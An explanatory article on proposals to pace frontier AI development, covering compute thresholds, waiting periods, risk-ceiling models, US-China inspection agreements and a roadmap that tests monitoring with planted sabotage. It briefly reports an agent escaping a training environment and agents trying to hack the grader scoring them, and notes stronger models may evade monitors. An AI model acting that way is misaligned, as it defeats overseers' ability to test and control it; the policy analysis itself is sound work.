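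In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed mandatory testing of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a release. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

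An older academic plan covers more of these questions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes national rules, an international inspection agency and a joint project by the United States and its allies. The joint project would start with a pilot, expand depending on the pilot's results, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Countries would have a strong reason to take part, because those without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

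| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei's essays | Training, release and use in AI research | A new frontier model, or abilities that outrun its safeguards | Government agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies |
| OpenAI, June | Public release, for a fixed time | A model among the most capable | A federal testing centre |
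| OpenAI, November | How far AI surpasses people | A capability threshold | Not stated |
| Belfield | Large training runs, release and chip imports | Training that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations | Regulators, auditors and an international agency |

Belfield's trigger is the easiest to check, since a developer can estimate how many calculations a training run will need before starting it. But the trigger becomes less effective as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the calculations and stay well below the threshold. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less useful if progress came mainly from better methods.

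### Dates, conditions and waiting periods

A fixed date is easy to check and lets suppliers and customers plan, but it arrives whether or not the safety work has succeeded. Making the next step depend on a safety result avoids this problem, but someone has to measure the result, and its timing is unknown.

Suppose the safety work for a large training run is equally likely to take three or 12 months. If the developer may start training after six months, it will either wait three months longer than necessary or start six months before the safety work is finished. If it must wait until the work is finished, it avoids both errors and waits 7.5 months on average, provided the test of the result is reliable. But it can't tell its investors when training will start, and if the safety problem has no solution, the condition becomes a permanent ban.

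Dates and conditions can also be combined, but small differences in wording matter a lot. "No earlier than July, and only after passing the test" delays the start if safety work runs late. "After passing the test, or in July at the latest" lets the developer start in July with no evidence of safety. OpenAI's June proposal takes the second form, because a developer could release its model if the testing centre missed its deadline. This would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but underfunding the centre would also let models through untested.

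Amodei's waiting period would start when a model has "significantly greater capabilities" and end after a set number of days. It would give evaluators time to find problems but wouldn't require the developer to fix them. An agency could extend the wait, and the government could separately block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The rule's effectiveness would depend heavily on who defines "significantly greater", since a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements if the definition allowed it.

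The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, has estimated the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The delay grows because a model that starts helping late also delays its successor.

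### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short and wants AI companies to stop.

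Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

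The AI Futures Project estimates, however, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. The postponement is so much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues, and researchers can use what they learn in the meantime when the large run starts. Six weeks may still be expensive for a company that wants to sell the new model, and valuable to the engineers securing it, but delaying one run is a poor way to slow the whole research programme.

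The delay is mostly tied to a date, though Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic has not published a result that would show it was ready, so outsiders can't tell whether it starts in January because the safeguards work or because six weeks have passed.

OpenAI has also paused training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to do so. The company says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop on its own after something has visibly gone wrong, but a safety milestone has to stop it before that happens.

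### Promising both low risk and little delay

A government that wanted to pace AI might promise the public that the risk will stay low and promise industry that development won't fall far behind schedule. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies when a government can keep both promises. Gan models a developer that divides its compute among customers, capability research (making models stronger) and safety research. The promise to the public is a *risk ceiling*, which caps the chance of catastrophe in each month, and the promise to industry is a *development deadline*, which caps how late any level of ability may arrive.

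The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its compute doubles every six months. In the model, a catastrophe means that humans permanently lose control of AI, and its probability at full speed is 75%. These figures are mostly the AI Futures Project's judgements or Gan's assumptions, and nobody has measured the risk.

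Some of the danger comes from having a model in use, so it adds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet, so it depends on how far the developer advances rather than how fast. Slowing down without doing more safety research therefore spreads the danger of each advance over more time but adds months of exposure to existing models. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. If *S* is the amount of knowledge, the monthly risk is

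risk without protection × *e*^(−*S*).

Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the risk.

In the example, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the risk 5.8 times. If the developer put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months (the normal 18 plus 12 of delay), which is enough time, although the developer also has to do its capability research in that period. But if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work takes 34 months, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

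Gan proposes doing safety research first. The developer puts all its compute into safety for up to a year and then follows its original development path. Because compute quadruples in a year, the capability research that would have taken half of it at the start takes only an eighth after the delay, which leaves much more for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main estimate, 7.5 months of initial safety research are enough, and customers lose only about 4% over five years.

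AI companies are unlikely to volunteer for two years without customers. The plan also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will keep much stronger ones safe. Early research is less useful if its findings go out of date. The model represents a rival only as a 12-month deadline, so it can't show how a real competitor would respond.

Even a low monthly ceiling on risk may allow a large total risk. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a ceiling of 1% a month for each company. A constant risk of 1% a month adds up to a 26% chance of catastrophe over 30 months (1 − *e*^(−0.30)). The total is lower under Gan's plan because the risk stays well below the ceiling for much of the time. Enforcing any such ceiling would also require assessors to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

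Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving a moderate amount of compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, could reduce the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any new ability. If the risk at full speed is only 25%, it falls to 14%. Taking the compute from capability research instead sacrifices less when finishing sooner would not free much compute for customers. A rule that specified each use's share of compute would not require measuring risk, but inspectors would have to tell safety research from capability research. That would be difficult because the same experiment can serve both purposes, and a company could relabel its projects.

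### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Even if American developers met every safety milestone, a foreign rival might have met none. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that the follower would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If Anthropic's delay really set the United States back six weeks, it would use between a sixth and a third of that lead. A delay of two or three days would use almost none of it, but would also provide almost no extra time.

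In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer to the objection that China will not slow down. Amodei argues that the United States can still take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills on chip controls, and his plan also includes talks with China. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Lifland replies that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China. Domestic rules might achieve much of what is needed if Amodei is right that a year or two is enough, but if Lifland is right, they can only give the two countries more time to negotiate.

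The AI Futures Project imagines such an agreement in Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and start again in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in data centres that the inspectors audit. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tests this kind of agreement and finds that it weakens over time.

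In the model, inspectors have to detect cheating sooner the longer a pause lasts, because both countries keep adding compute. Compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. If a secret project would need 12 months to cross a given gap in ability at the starting speed, it would need six months a year later and three months a year after that.

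In Gan's example, the follower's time to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. The fall is slower than in the simple calculation because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and compute does not speed up that spread. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring. After 18.9 months, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating.

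Better terms can make the agreement last longer. It can last 25.5 months if both countries do safety research that the other can verify, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth starting. The longest of these periods is just over half of Plan A's five-year pause. Two countries with equal compute have a harder problem, because the follower could catch up in 4.4 months.

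These months depend heavily on assumptions about what each country would gain from winning or cooperating. The monitoring cost also leaves out the risk that inspectors may learn military secrets, which is an important reason countries resist them. On the other hand, the model lets compute grow freely. An agreement that also limited new chips and data centres would give inspectors more time, and chips are easier to count than experiments.

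Gan also finds that a domestic risk ceiling can backfire if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because it slows the leader late in development, when both countries have dangerous models and the follower can catch up. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly, so they do not have this effect in the example. A government that wants to act before it has an agreement would therefore do better to start slowing development early than to wait until the risk is near its limit.

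### A roadmap with three tracks

The following hypothetical roadmap shows how a developer might tie one large training run to a safety result. It has separate tracks for compute, evaluation and safety evidence.

| Stage | Compute | Evaluation | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Reserve chips and power for the full run | Publish the test rules but keep the questions secret | Explain how monitoring would catch a model that sabotages its work |
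| March 2027 | Train a trial model with a tenth of the compute | Outside evaluators measure the trial model's abilities | Evaluators plant 300 acts of sabotage |
| April 2027 at the earliest | Start the full run only if monitoring caught all 300 | Test the partly trained model every two weeks | Stop if its abilities exceed the forecast or monitoring fails |
| After training | Keep the model out of AI research for at least 60 days | Repeat all the ability tests | Plant 300 new acts before the wait can end |

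The full run can start no earlier than April, and only after the monitoring passes. If it fails, the developer can use the reserved chips for customers or safety research. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to a company filing that Gan quotes, so a wait need not leave expensive machines idle. But data centres take years to plan, so the developer will have committed most of the money long before it knows the safety result, and its managers will want the test to go well.

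Allowing retests is the easiest way to weaken the rule. A monitoring system that misses 1% of sabotage has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 acts. With four attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to 18% (1 − 0.951⁴). But forbidding retests would be too harsh, because even a system that misses only 0.1% of sabotage fails about a quarter of the time. A sensible compromise is to allow another attempt only after the developer has changed the system, and to use a larger set of new acts of sabotage.

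The evaluators also need independence and access. A public agency, rather than the company, should choose them. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could see whether the company had quietly moved its capability research to a model outside the test. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators.

### Whether the measures would hold

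The roadmap needs a measure of ability that works before, during and after training. One option is an index that combines many tests into one score. Suppose the best score normally rises by 12 points a year, and the roadmap requires new safety evidence for every four-point rise. At that pace a developer would need new evidence three times a year, but a single model that raised the best score by eight points would pass two thresholds at once.

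Such an index also comes too late to control training, because evaluators need a working model to test. OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a basis for shared safety standards and publishes OpenAI's own scores. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers can track perplexity throughout pretraining, so a falling score could trigger a pause before the model is finished.

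Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because models divide text into different pieces. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a total probability of one in a million. If one divides it into three pieces, its perplexity is 1,000,000^(1/3) = 100. If the other divides it into six, its perplexity is 1,000,000^(1/6) = 10, although it predicted the sentence no better. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character on the same text, but the scores would still be hard to compare because the models are trained on different data.

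Perplexity also misses what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from teaching models to reason. A limit based only on perplexity would not have restricted any of that progress. The roadmap should therefore require a new safety test when either perplexity or the broader index passes its threshold.

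There may be little time to correct a bad measure. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the first half of the gain in ability takes about 15 months and the second half takes three, and those last three months account for three quarters of the danger. The figures are illustrative, but if progress speeds up anything like this, a roadmap reviewed yearly might not be reviewed at all during the most dangerous period. The first milestones should apply to the next large training run.

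Safety evidence is the weakest track. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Lifland thinks that disputed judgement calls about whether to block models are hard to avoid, given the current state of risk assessment. Models may also interfere with the tests. Amodei notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. A stronger model may be better at evading its monitors.

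A perfect result on the trial model in March could be out of date by the time the full model is ready, so the roadmap repeats the test during and after training. Even when repeated, the test measures only how well monitoring catches planted sabotage of the kinds the evaluators thought of. OpenAI wants its first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so its limit would depend on a test with the same weakness.

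Lifland argues that such weaknesses make it a mistake to rely on safety evidence now. The AI Futures Project prefers a direct cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could start enforcing a cap without agreeing on how safe a model is, though they would still have to identify which work counts as research. A cap would also need a rule for when to end it. A government could set one now and loosen it only when developers produced stronger safety evidence, so weak tests would prolong the wait rather than allow an early start.

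### Antitrust law and the companies' own interests

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to postpone their next models, a court might rule the agreement an illegal limit on output, whatever their reasons. The antitrust exemption that helped Sematech covers only joint research. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree on. OpenAI wants legal certainty for developers to share evaluation methods, warnings about attackers and lessons from incidents. That certainty would help them run the tests in the three-track roadmap, but OpenAI's list does not include agreements on when to train. A law could avoid much of the legal risk by having an agency set the milestone. Each company would then wait because the law required it, and could give its training schedule to the agency without showing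 it to rivals. A company can also wait on its own, as Anthropic has, but it then has no assurance that others will do the same.

Asking for regulation can also serve a company's interests. Strict tests might keep out smaller competitors that can't afford large safety teams. Anthropic published its second plan less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Belfield replies that a high compute threshold affects only a handful of very rich companies, whose compliance costs are small compared with their training costs. A pause at the frontier can also hurt the leaders, because it gives other companies time to catch up.

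Safety milestones are more likely to favor leading companies if the rules apply only to new models. A company whose model had already passed a capability threshold could keep selling it, while a competitor would need new safety evidence to reach the same level. Requiring the same evidence for existing models would remove this advantage. It would also show whether the leaders were willing to meet their own standard.

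The companies disagree about how much state law a federal law should replace. OpenAI wants it to override state laws on the same risks, so that developers have one set of rules. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and says that following AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits when its carelessness causes harm. If the federal milestones proved weak, Amodei's version would let states and courts respond, while OpenAI's would leave the response mainly to the courts.
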